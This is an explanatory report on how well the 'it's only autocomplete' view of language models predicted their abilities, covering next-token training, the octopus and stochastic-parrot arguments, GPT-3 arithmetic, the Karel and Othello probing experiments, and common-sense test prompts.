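# How well "it's only autocomplete" predicted what language models could do

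## What "only autocomplete" says and how to score it as a prediction

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which their makers train on much of the written internet. Since about 2020, many linguists, philosophers, computer scientists and journalists have explained these systems in terms of that one operation. They have called the model autocomplete on a grand scale, a blurry copy of the web or, in the phrase of a well-known 2021 paper, a "stochastic parrot". Such explanations are deflationary, meaning that they describe a system by a simple process and suggest that nothing more needs explaining.

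People who call a language model "only autocomplete" usually go on to say or imply that such a system will never be able to do some particular thing, such as plan several steps ahead or prove a new theorem. Anyone can check these predictions. This report covers ten of them and how they had fared by December 2026. To score them, we first need to know what "autocomplete" describes, because the word fits some parts of a modern system much better than others.

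### Predicting the next token

*Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the example of a model that receives the words "so long and thanks for". The model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "of" close to zero. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at once. Tokens are often whole words and sometimes fragments. GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics".

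The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Suppose each word in "The kettle is hot" is one token, with these made-up probabilities: 0.05 for "The" as the opening word, 0.001 for "kettle" after "The", 0.3 for "is" after "The kettle", and 0.1 for "hot" after "The kettle is". Their product is 0.0000015, or 1.5 in a million. Any particular sentence is improbable, so only comparisons matter. If "Tuesday" had a probability of one in a million as the last word, "The kettle is Tuesday" would be 100,000 times less probable than "The kettle is hot".

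Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, gives the usual formula, the cross-entropy L = −Σ p(i) log q(i), where q(i) is the probability that the model gave to token i, and p(i) is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others. The loss is therefore minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. For the kettle sentence, with natural logarithms, the four losses are 3.00, 6.91, 1.20 and 2.30. Their sum, 13.41, is minus the logarithm of the product above, so lowering the loss is the same as raising the probability of the training text. After each batch of text, the training procedure calculates how the loss would change with each of the model's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers (GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion), and adjusts them all slightly to reduce the loss. If one such adjustment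 raises the probability of "hot" from 0.1 to 0.2, the loss on that word drops from 2.30 to 1.61.

The program writes by picking a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adding it to the text and running again on the longer text. Researchers call this sampling. Pietsch notes that the most human-like prose comes from letting the program sometimes pick a less probable token.

Many tasks can be framed as predicting the next word. To find out whether a sentence is favourable, Jurafsky and Martin suggest giving the model "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative".

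### What developers add after pretraining

Developers call this first stage pretraining, and a model with no further training behaves oddly in conversation. In a 2026 column for The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, the journalist Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a small, early OpenAI model that was only pretrained. GPT-2 continued the sentence with a fictional president who resigned under fire and entered Congress in 1887. Piper concludes that almost all the intelligent behaviour of current systems comes from later stages of training.

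That goes too far. GPT-2 is weak by modern standards, as Piper admits, and the form of the prompt matters. The web is full of questions followed by answers, so a good pretrained model given "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:" will favour "Charles" and then "Darwin", as Jurafsky and Martin explain. A reader objected under Piper's column that nearly all the information in a finished model is already there after pretraining. The reader is probably right about the information, if not about the behaviour.

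Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, which is more next-token prediction on hundreds of thousands of questions and instructions with suitable responses. Training on human ratings often comes next. People rank several responses to the same prompt, developers train a second model to turn such rankings into a numerical score, and they then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Reasoning models get further training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. The model writes out intermediate steps, a program checks the final answer, and the training strengthens whatever steps led to correct answers.

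An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. Some of its output is commands, which other software runs. The software adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. Piper was using one such agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, to modify a video game. When the game crashed, Piper mentioned a screenshot of the error message, and the agent found the image, worked out the fault and fixed it.

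Pretraining is autocomplete without qualification, and so is instruction tuning, which changes the text but keeps the loss. Training on ratings or checked answers is different. The model has no hidden next word to match, the reward depends on the whole response, and the resulting probabilities no longer estimate how any existing text continues. In every system, including agents, the model still gives each possible next token a probability, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats. In the blog post *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, Boris the Brave (2026) would reserve "next token prediction" for the first stage of training. Piper's critic held that later training merely "shifts the distribution of predictions" and that the models are next-token predictors throughout. The critic is right about how the models produce text, but the blog post is right about what the later training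 rewards.

### A fact, a mechanism and a ceiling

"It only predicts the next word" can be a fact about training, that developers adjusted the model to lower its loss on the next token. It can be a claim that the mechanism inside is shallow, like looking up which words tend to follow which. Or it can be a prediction that a system trained this way will be unable to do some named thing. Nobody disputes the fact about training, and experiments can test the claim about the mechanism. Only the third claim can fail as a prediction, and writers often infer it directly from the fact about training, as though it followed.

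Suppose that the training text contains "4,817 + 2,596 =" and that the next token is "7,413" (real tokenizers would split the number, but that doesn't affect the argument). A model that has learned only that some four-digit number comes next must spread its probability over 9,000 candidates, for a loss of about 9.1. A model that can add can put nearly all its probability on 7,413, for a loss close to zero. Memorizing the answers wouldn't be enough, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers and no collection of text is likely to include more than a fraction of those sums. To predict the answers well, then, a model has to add, by carrying digits or by an equivalent method. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that children, too, learn addition partly because nothing else correctly predicts the teacher's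 next word after "three plus three is".

None of this proves that any given model learned to add. Training can fail to produce a method for addition, and early models were poor at long sums. Millière and Buckner explain that part of the problem was tokenization. GPT-3 read "940" as one token but "941" as "9" and "41", so it grouped digits inconsistently. This limited the model's ability, but the limit came from how engineers had split the input, not from the goal of predicting the next token.

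Knowing that a model was trained to predict the next word also doesn't tell us how it does so. Researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is literally next-token prediction, since a line break is a token. According to Alexander, the model represents quantities such as the position in the line as points along a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the helix.

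### The redescription fallacy and the deflationist's answer

Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for concluding that a system cannot have a capacity simply because its operations can also be described in less abstract, more deflationary terms. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a set of hammers that strike strings, and a brain could not think because it is a lot of neurons that fire. They accept the argument as valid if the critic adds evidence that a system of that description is inherently incapable of the thing in question. This condition is useful for comparing the ten cases, because some authors tried to meet it and others offered only the description.

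Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue from what things are for. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because its makers reworked it for children, adding colours and moulds. WD-40 was made to drive water out of machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little sign that the company ever reworked the basic product for that purpose, so they hold that it is still "just a water displacer". Language models are like Play-Doh in this respect, because they are post-trained to answer questions and give advice.

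This argument is about classification, so even if the deflationist is right about what a language model *is*, it doesn't follow that its abilities are limited. WD-40 lubricates well, and anyone who reasoned from "just a water displacer" to "will not help with a stiff hinge" would have been wrong. Murray Shanahan, whom Grzankowski, Downes and Forber quote as a spokesman for the view they oppose, calls next-token prediction an "engineering fact" about these models, but also finds it noteworthy that it is enough for reasoning problems that are new to them.

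The most damaging complaint for anyone scoring "only autocomplete" as a prediction comes from *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025). The paper points out that next-token prediction on broad data is "a maximally general description" that covers many different tasks. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", for example, is also an exercise in logic. A worse problem is that the description fits every output equally, since a model predicts the next token whether it solves a puzzle or botches it. The description therefore gives no basis for forecasting which will happen, and people tend to bring it in afterwards. The paper is mainly about whether models have minds, and on that question it concedes that when a model reports conscious experience, its training on human reports of experience may well be the whole explanation. But the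 complaint about forecasting applies just as well to ability, so any claimed limit on what models can do must rest on a further premise, which the reader should ask to see.

A deflationist can reasonably answer that a training task makes some abilities more likely than others. A model in training encounters "2 + 2" constantly and "4,817 + 2,596" perhaps never, so training rewards it far more for getting small sums right. Pretraining rewards likely continuations whether or not they are true, and as Millière and Buckner say, it gives a model no intrinsic preference for truthful text. If the professors in the corpus are mostly men, the model will continue "The professor said that" with "he". Researchers have since used premises like these to predict particular errors, and then found those errors in working models. Even Alexander, who dismisses talk of parrots, accepts that a system's strengths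 and weaknesses depend on what it learned to predict. This answer supports claims that some tasks will be hard or unreliable for a given model, though the support weakens as post-training adds other rewards. It doesn't show that language models will never be able to do those tasks.

### Turning a description into a prediction

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, worked out how to score such material before any of the present systems existed. They count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including statements that something is impossible, because these also limit what one should expect to see. When a text is purely philosophical, they try to extract the most reasonable falsifiable version of its claims, and they accept that its author may disown the result. They also warn against exaggerating an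 opponent's claim to make it easier to refute.

Scoring each of the ten cases takes four steps. The first is to quote and date the claim. The second is to name the ability it rules out, no more strongly than the wording supports. The third is to find the first public result that tests that ability and check whether a success could be due to contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. Freshly written questions are the best protection against this, because companies seldom publish their training data. The fourth is to judge the stated reason separately from whether the prediction was right, since, as Luu observes in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, a 2026 review of one sceptic's forecasts, a person can be wrong throughout for sensible reasons or right throughout for bad ones.

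The case of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked AI research in 1965, shows why the last step matters. Armstrong and colleagues find that he was often right and for the right reasons, for instance in saying that computers would have trouble with ambiguous language. He was wrong to suggest that computers might be near the limit of what they could do. Dreyfus later denied ever calling AI's achievements impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues set that denial aside and score the 1965 text. With recent authors, it seems fairer to report their reply and still score their original words.

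Each claim then gets one of five verdicts:

- "Failed": the author ruled something out for good, or for a stated period, and a model did it.
- "Held": the limit was still there in December 2026, although people had tried to get past it.
- "Held for a time": the author described the models of the day correctly, and later models got past the limit.
- "Open": no public result settles the matter, or the results conflict.
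- "Not a prediction": no observable ability hangs on the claim, whether or not it is true.

The classic case of "not a prediction" is the Chinese Room, John Searle's 1980 thought experiment about a man who follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding a word. Searle granted that a program might match human performance completely and denied only that it would understand anything, so no test of ability can refute him. Yet Armstrong and colleagues extracted three testable predictions from remarks and intuitions surrounding the argument, so a single text can need more than one verdict. A June 2025 article in *The Atlantic* by Tyler Austin Harper also needs more than one. Harper wrote that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything, a claim that names no task. But Piper reports that he has also promoted the article as a rebuttal to the idea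 that AI will transform employment in the short term, and economists can measure employment.

The method is biased against sceptics. When someone confidently says a model will never do something and one does it within a year, people repeat the failed prediction for years, but hardly anyone keeps a list of the modest warnings that came true. Ten well-known cases therefore cannot show how often sceptics in general were right.

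Later systems also differ in kind from those the authors described. Someone who wrote in 2020 about a pure language model, trained only to predict text, can fairly object if the counterexample is a 2026 agent with a search engine, a code interpreter and long training on problems whose answers were checked. The solution is to record what kind of system passed the test and keep a separate verdict for pure language models where the author limited the claim to them. The objection is weaker if the author still applies the old description to the new systems.

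## The octopus test and the stochastic parrot

Unlike many deflationary accounts of language models, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) named specific tasks that the models would fail at. In this 2020 paper, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, of Saarland University, argued that a program trained only on text cannot learn what the text means and therefore cannot do certain jobs. The paper came out of a long argument on Twitter in 2018. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, recounts that it won the prize for best thematic paper at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The paper also supplied much of the reasoning behind "stochastic parrot", a phrase that Bender and three other researchers introduced a year later.

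### The argument from form to meaning

Bender and Koller use "form" for whatever is observable in language, such as marks on a page or the movements of a speaker's mouth. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language. They write it as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the purposes for which people speak. A pair (e, i) belongs to M if e can evoke i, and understanding e means getting from e to i. When someone says "Open the window!", e is the sentence and i is the speaker's wish to have an actual window opened.

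Part of this work depends on the conventions of the language, which give each expression a standing meaning that stays the same from one use to the next. The listener has to supply the rest. For example, a photographer who asks you to "do a Napoleon" wants you to put a hand inside your coat, a meaning you won't find in a dictionary.

The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and things outside language.
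2. A language model is any system trained only to predict strings of text, so its training data contain expressions and nothing else.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information to recover the other half of each pair.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it processes.

The first premise is a definition, and the second is in effect one too, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute the third. To support the third, Bender and Koller cite research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants learning English picked up the sound distinctions of Mandarin from short sessions with a speaker, but not from television or radio. These findings are about how children learn, and children don't learn by predicting billions of words of text.

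The third premise is also open to doubt, because people wrote the training text about the world, so the way things are affects which words follow which. Bender and Koller accept this, and say that a model picks up "a reflection" of speakers' intents and of the meaning relation. But they deny that a learner could use that reflection to recover the intents or the meaning relation. How far a learner can get is surely a question for experiment, yet they present their answer as settled on theoretical grounds.

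### The octopus and the Java program

Their best-known support for the third premise is a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

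O handles small talk well because it has little to do with anything on the islands. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments. O has never come across a rope or a coconut and can only go by how B answered similar messages, so it replies, "Cool idea, great job!" This satisfies A only because A reads meaning into it. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. O would fail the test at this point, but the bear eats A before A can notice.

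The story's general moral is that O's use of language "will eventually diverge" from that of someone who can connect words with things. The paper also includes a related claim that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". The verdict on both statements is "not a prediction", because "eventually" sets no date and "sufficiently sensitive" sets no level of difficulty, so no run of good answers could count against either.

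The bear example is more useful because we can test whether a text-only system gives A any help. Bender and Koller tried this with GPT-2 in December 2019 and printed its first five continuations without selecting among them. In one, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, it was to place the sticks over one's head, which would supposedly stop the heart and remove all fear. A third included the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt" and turned into a news item about a captured grizzly. They concluded that GPT-2 did not know the meaning of the prompt.

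A 2026 chatbot gives A sensible advice, but it is not a counterexample, because developers have trained it on human ratings and usually on pictures too. For a pure language model, the verdict on the bear is "open". The octopus may also be a poor stand-in for such a model, since O has overheard only two castaways, while the web contains many accounts of bear attacks and survival manuals. Bender and Koller answer that the amount of text is irrelevant because O can listen for as long as he likes. But listening to the same two people for longer would not give O the variety of text found on the web. *To Dissect an Octopus* treats the test as an illustration of the argument rather than a diagnostic for real systems, which seems the better interpretation.

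Two further thought experiments are stricter. In one, a model learns from English text and, separately, from a large set of unlabelled photographs, and must then answer questions such as "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" Today's systems answer such questions, but their developers train them on pictures paired with related text. Bender and Koller had said that such added data might well be enough, so these systems don't test the claim.

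In the other thought experiment, a model learns from all the well-formed code in the programming language Java on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The model gets only the code, with no compiler and no examples of what any program does when it runs. Someone then asks it to execute a program and give the output. Meaning in a programming language is the relation between programs and the functions they compute, so running code correctly is a reasonable test of understanding. Bender and Koller call the test ridiculous and "patently unfair", which they say is the point, because the training data lack what the model would need.

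Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code that specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner might get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer equipped it to identify and interpret them. This condition is the most precise empirical claim in the paper's main text, and it was later tested almost directly.

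### "Three plus five equals"

Bender and Koller made their boldest claim in an appendix. They regarded arithmetic as another world outside language, which a model would have to connect with words to answer questions about it. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and printed five continuations. Four gave a number (seven, six, ten and five), and the other turned the words into a line of dialogue in a story. They concluded that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM".

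OpenAI posted its paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), in May 2020. Bender and Koller presented theirs at a conference that began on 5 July, so the counterexample was public before their claim was formally published, although they could not have known of it when they ran their tests. GPT-3 was a pure language model in exactly their sense. OpenAI's researchers gave it 2,000 random problems of each type and counted only exact answers as correct. The scores below are rounded percentages of correct answers. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists them alongside the model's other results. "With examples" means the prompt included some solved problems of the same type. The model's parameters did not change.

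| Digits in each number | Addition, no examples | Addition, with examples | Subtraction, no examples | Subtraction, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77 | 100 | 58 | 99 |
| 3 | 34 | 80 | 48 | 94 |
| 4 | 4 | 26 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

GPT-3 may have memorized the answers to two-digit sums. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100, and the web must contain a great many of those sums. "Three plus five equals eight" is certainly somewhere in the training text, so GPT-3 could have completed that phrase from memory alone. The claim as worded fails whether or not it did. Three-digit sums are a better test of the reasoning behind the claim, because there are a million ordered pairs of numbers below 1,000. The researchers searched the training data for their three-digit problems, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17 of the 2,000 addition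 problems. A similar search found two of the subtraction problems. They did not search for every way of writing a sum, but GPT-3's wrong answers also suggest that it was calculating. It often failed to carry a 1, a mistake that comes from working out a sum rather than recalling it.

The prediction about "any pure LM" failed. Bender and Koller had generalized from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. GPT-3 had the same kind of training but about 226 times as many parameters, and the difference in size mattered a lot. Even a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got two-digit sums right only about half the time.

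Later models also overcame the more modest limit that the poor scores on longer numbers might suggest. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested simple addition and subtraction on four models that had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned. The two Llama 3 models got everything right, and OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 scored between 98.5% and 99.5%.

The reasoning behind the prediction also fails. Bender and Koller argued that because people always have new things to say, an octopus that doesn't grasp meaning "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". They overlooked that it could use a general procedure, such as carrying digits in addition, instead of grasping meaning or memorizing an endless list.

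Bender and Koller could still reply that GPT-3 adds without knowing what "plus" means. But then the task never required meaning, so lacking it was no reason to expect GPT-3 to fail. Their paper makes a similar argument about translation. Researchers had begun to build translation systems by training language models on separate texts in two languages, with no paired sentences. Bender and Koller wrote that if such systems became as accurate as ones trained on paired sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding.

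GPT-3 came fairly close to that test. *a survey on GPT-3* lists its scores on BLEU, a measure of how far a translation overlaps with a human one. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 39.2 from French into English, against 35.0 for the best specially trained system, and 40.6 from German into English, against 40.2. It did much worse from English into French, scoring 32.6 against 45.6. GPT-3's training text mixed languages freely, so this was not quite the experiment that Bender and Koller had in mind. But if every task that a text-only model masters turns out afterwards not to have needed meaning, then the claim that such a model "cannot learn meaning" rules nothing out, and only its predictions about tasks named in advance can be scored.

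### A model trained on programs for a robot

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested the proviso about unit tests. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Their version had five operations: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training text began with five pairs of eight-by-eight grids, written out square by square, each pair showing the world before and after a program ran. The program itself followed, as a sequence of six to ten operations.

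They generated 500,000 such texts from random programs and trained a model with 350 million parameters from scratch to predict the next token. They did not tell the model that the grids were inputs and outputs, build in any means of interpreting them, or give it any grid showing the world partway through a program. To test it, they gave it 10,000 new sets of grid pairs and had it write a program for each set. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs turned all five starting grids into the right final ones.

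The model acquired the skill late in training. About a fifth of the way through, it answered every problem with the same program, which picked up a marker nine times. It was right about 10% of the time at the halfway point and about 25% at three quarters. Nearly all the remaining improvement came in the last quarter, after its programs had stopped becoming more varied.

Jin and Rinard also tested whether the model kept track of the robot. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some fact from a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. They trained theirs to read the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle, after each operation that the model wrote. The best probe's average score over the three was 82.3%. During the second half of training, the probes' scores rose closely in line with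 the share of correct programs.

A probe's success is hard to interpret, because the activations might hold only a list of the operations so far, which the probe has learned to execute. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the operations meant, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, "move" turned it left, and so on. They worked out where the robot would go under these rules and trained new probes to read the new positions from the old activations. If the activations held only a list, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones. Instead, the best probe's score fell from 82.3% to 76.1%, and a simpler probe's fell from 79.1% to 66.7%. Swapping only left and right lowered the score by about two points, as one might expect, since the new path is then often a mirror image of the old. The size of these drops is the evidence that the activations hold more than a list. The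 82.3% alone proves little, since a probe could score 76.1% under rules that the model had never encountered.

They also report that the activations carry information about where the robot will be after operations the model has not yet written. The evidence for this is weaker. Two operations ahead, the best probe scored 77.3%, against 75.6% for assuming that nothing would change. One operation ahead, the probe did worse than that assumption.

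The verdict on the proviso is "failed", because the model learned to use examples of input and output without any special equipment. The strict Java case is different, because the Karel texts did contain inputs and outputs, which Bender and Koller had counted as partial grounding. The Karel programs also had no loops or conditions, and the model had to write them, not run them. Jin and Rinard also cite a 2021 proof by Merrill and colleagues that the meaning of some programs cannot be learned from text, although the proof relies on strong assumptions that the Karel experiment doesn't meet. The verdict is "open" for code that comes with no examples or descriptions of what it does. This case matters little in practice, because real collections of code are full of tests and of comments on what programs do.

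### The Othello board

The other well-known experiment uses Othello, a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Players take turns placing a disc, which flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style model on game records. Each record was only a list of squares, such as C5 followed by C6, and the vocabulary was the 60 squares where a player can move. The records didn't include colours, flips or the board's layout, and nothing built into the model marked C4 as a neighbour of B4.

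After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorization, Li and colleagues trained the model again on games that never opened with C5, one of four possible first moves, which left out a quarter of all possible games. The error rate on games the model had never encountered was still only 0.02%.

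Nonlinear probes could then read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. On an untrained model, the same kind of probe was wrong more than 25% of the time. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, had error rates above 20%. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that this was because the model represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time.

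Both teams also tested whether the model uses this board. Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The alteration reduced the average number of errors, measured against the new board, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can produce. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect just by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. So the model's predictions depend on what the probes found.

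Later work has both supported and limited the result. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the study on seven language models with other probing methods, and again found evidence that the models track the board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how well one could guess the colours from simple facts about the moves, such as who had played on a square and how long ago, without simulating any flips. The claim that the model tracks the board is best supported against these baselines when the labels are "mine" and "yours".

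The training data also mattered. Li and colleagues had trained a second model on about 112,000 championship games, and its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time. It passed the usual probe tests. But when *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) forced games away from the model's predicted moves, this model failed immediately, while the one trained on random games continued almost perfectly. A probe can therefore find a representation of the board even in a model that fails once play departs from its predictions.

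*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) instead tested how models extrapolate from a small amount of new information. In Othello, models treated positions as alike when they allowed the same next moves, even if the boards differed. That is roughly what one would expect from training that rewards legal next moves. Nanda and colleagues had noticed something similar late in games, when their model often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board.

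The experiments refute the cruder idea that training on text prediction can produce only a store of surface correlations, but they don't show that the model has learned meaning as Bender and Koller define it. A learner can reconstruct an Othello board from the list of moves alone, whereas no list of sentences determines what a coconut is in the same way. Bender and Koller had also said in advance that internal representations do not count as meanings, because nothing interprets them.

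Whether a language model has a coherent picture of a task may matter less for predicting its ability than either side supposed. A critic could be right that it lacks one and still be wrong that it will fail. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* also gave large language models puzzles about who sits where. The models were very good at solving them when the clues fixed the whole arrangement, but none scored above 0.60 on a measure of whether they could tell different situations apart. A true model of the puzzle would score 1.

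### The parrot and its authors' replies

Bender wrote the 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Most of it concerns the harms of ever-larger models. The famous phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance) comes from a single sentence, which describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" observed in its training data, "according to probabilistic information about how they combine ...".

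The sentence contains no prediction that a model will fail a particular task. People have since used the phrase for several quite different claims, only some of which can be refuted.

Taken literally, the claim that a language model stitches together sequences it has observed describes an older kind of program, which counted how often short sequences of words occurred and chained them together. Such a program should fail when none of its stored sequences applies. Language models can succeed in such cases, as GPT-3's three-digit sums and the Othello games without C5 show, so the literal claim is false. Allowing shorter sequences could make it true, but if a sequence can be a single word, then every book ever written also consists of sequences its author had already observed, and the claim rules nothing out.

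Others use the phrase to mean that a model can learn nothing new after training. That claim is also testable, and there was evidence against it from GPT-3 before the parrot paper appeared. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes an invented puzzle with a random punctuation mark or space inserted between the letters of a word. GPT-3 recovered the word about 8% of the time with no examples and about 67% of the time with examples in the prompt. But when asked to reverse the letters of a word, it failed more than 99% of the time, with or without examples.

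A third use is to warn that a model's competence is brittle and will collapse on unfamiliar material. This warning was right about the Othello model trained on championship games but wrong about its twin, so it has to be judged separately for each model and task.

No test of ability can settle the remaining uses. Some people mean that a model has no communicative intent or no conscious experience. Others mean that language is a social practice in which speakers are accountable for what they say, and that a model cannot be held accountable. These may be good reasons to treat a model's output differently from a person's, but they would apply equally to a model that never made a mistake.

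In May 2026, Bender replied that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not an empirical hypothesis. This is largely fair for the 2021 sentence. Under the 2020 paper's definition of meaning, a model that has learned to add still has no intent when it produces "eight", so a better score does not make the description false. The verdict on "without any reference to meaning" is therefore "not a prediction". Even as a description, however, "haphazardly stitching together" observed sequences is inaccurate for how the Othello model finds a legal move. The reply also does not cover the 2020 paper itself, which said what "any pure LM" could not do and tried to show it with an experiment.

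In March, Margaret Mitchell (2026) argued in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* that the phrase applies to language models and not to the larger AI systems that developers build around them. Bender and Koller's 2020 paper supports this distinction. They defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. When they discussed systems that use such a model as one component and then train on another task, they wrote that "our arguments do not apply to such scenarios".

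Mitchell also says the phrase was meant to expose a mistake in reasoning, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that a fluent model is intelligent. That is a mistake, and A makes it when reading the octopus's messages. But it doesn't explain the results above, because nobody judged GPT-3's sums or the Othello moves by their fluency.

If the phrase covers only pure language models, it has little bearing on the products most people use, all of which have had further training. Some critics have drawn this conclusion themselves. Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks* describes "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for systems of agents, preferring to call them "stochastic flocks". It was prompted by a diagram that an Anthropic vice-president posted of how the agents in Claude Code work together. Bender has been less willing to limit the criticism in this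 way. Bender's 2025 book with Alex Hanna still uses the phrase "souped-up autocomplete", years after developers had begun to train their models on much more than next-word prediction.

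## Common-sense questions that models were expected to keep failing

Bender and Koller started from a theory of meaning and used GPT-2's mistakes to illustrate it, while other critics argued from the mistakes themselves. These critics asked a model everyday questions, published the silliest answers, and concluded that the model lacked something basic. Three sets of these questions became well known between 2020 and 2022. The answers were as silly as the critics said, but it is much less clear what they implied about later models.

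### Grape juice and a dining table

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review in August 2020. They doubted that it was an important step towards general intelligence and wrote that "you can never really trust what it says". OpenAI had refused them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran 157 tests for them, using about 80 prompts. He ran nearly every prompt twice, once at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, and once at a setting that lets it pick less probable ones.

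In one prompt, you pour yourself some cranberry juice and absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. You sniff it, but you have a cold and can't smell anything. You are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." The story was run four times under more than one setting, twice with a word missing. The drinker died in two of the runs and fell ill in one, and an alarmed brother appeared in the other.

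In another question, you want to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway, and GPT-3 has to say what you will do. At temperature 0, its answer was to remove the door, cut it in half with a table saw and take off the top half. At the other setting, its answer was to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. The article used the table saw answer.

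The full list is in Marcus and Davis's *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, where they say they designed the prompts to be difficult. They first tried the prompts on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3. They threw out any that got a reasonable answer there, without recording how many. Of the 157 tests that remained, they counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and warned that these numbers were "essentially meaningless".

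Marcus and Davis's tests are a poor estimate of how often GPT-3 failed at common sense, because they included only prompts that AI Dungeon had already failed. GPT-3 still succeeded on 45% of them. The comparison is rough, since AI Dungeon may have used a different version of the model, but many of AI Dungeon's failures evidently depended on the version, the settings or luck.

### Two re-runs in June 2022

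Marcus had published a similar list of GPT-2's failures in January 2020 and concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. In *My Bet*, a post from June 2022, Scott Alexander ran nine of those prompts through a newer version of GPT-3 and counted between five and seven good answers, depending on how strictly they were graded. He then ran six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed and gave the newer version 4.5 out of six. It no longer answered that drinking the grape juice was fatal, and it suggested removing the dining table's legs rather than the top half of the door.

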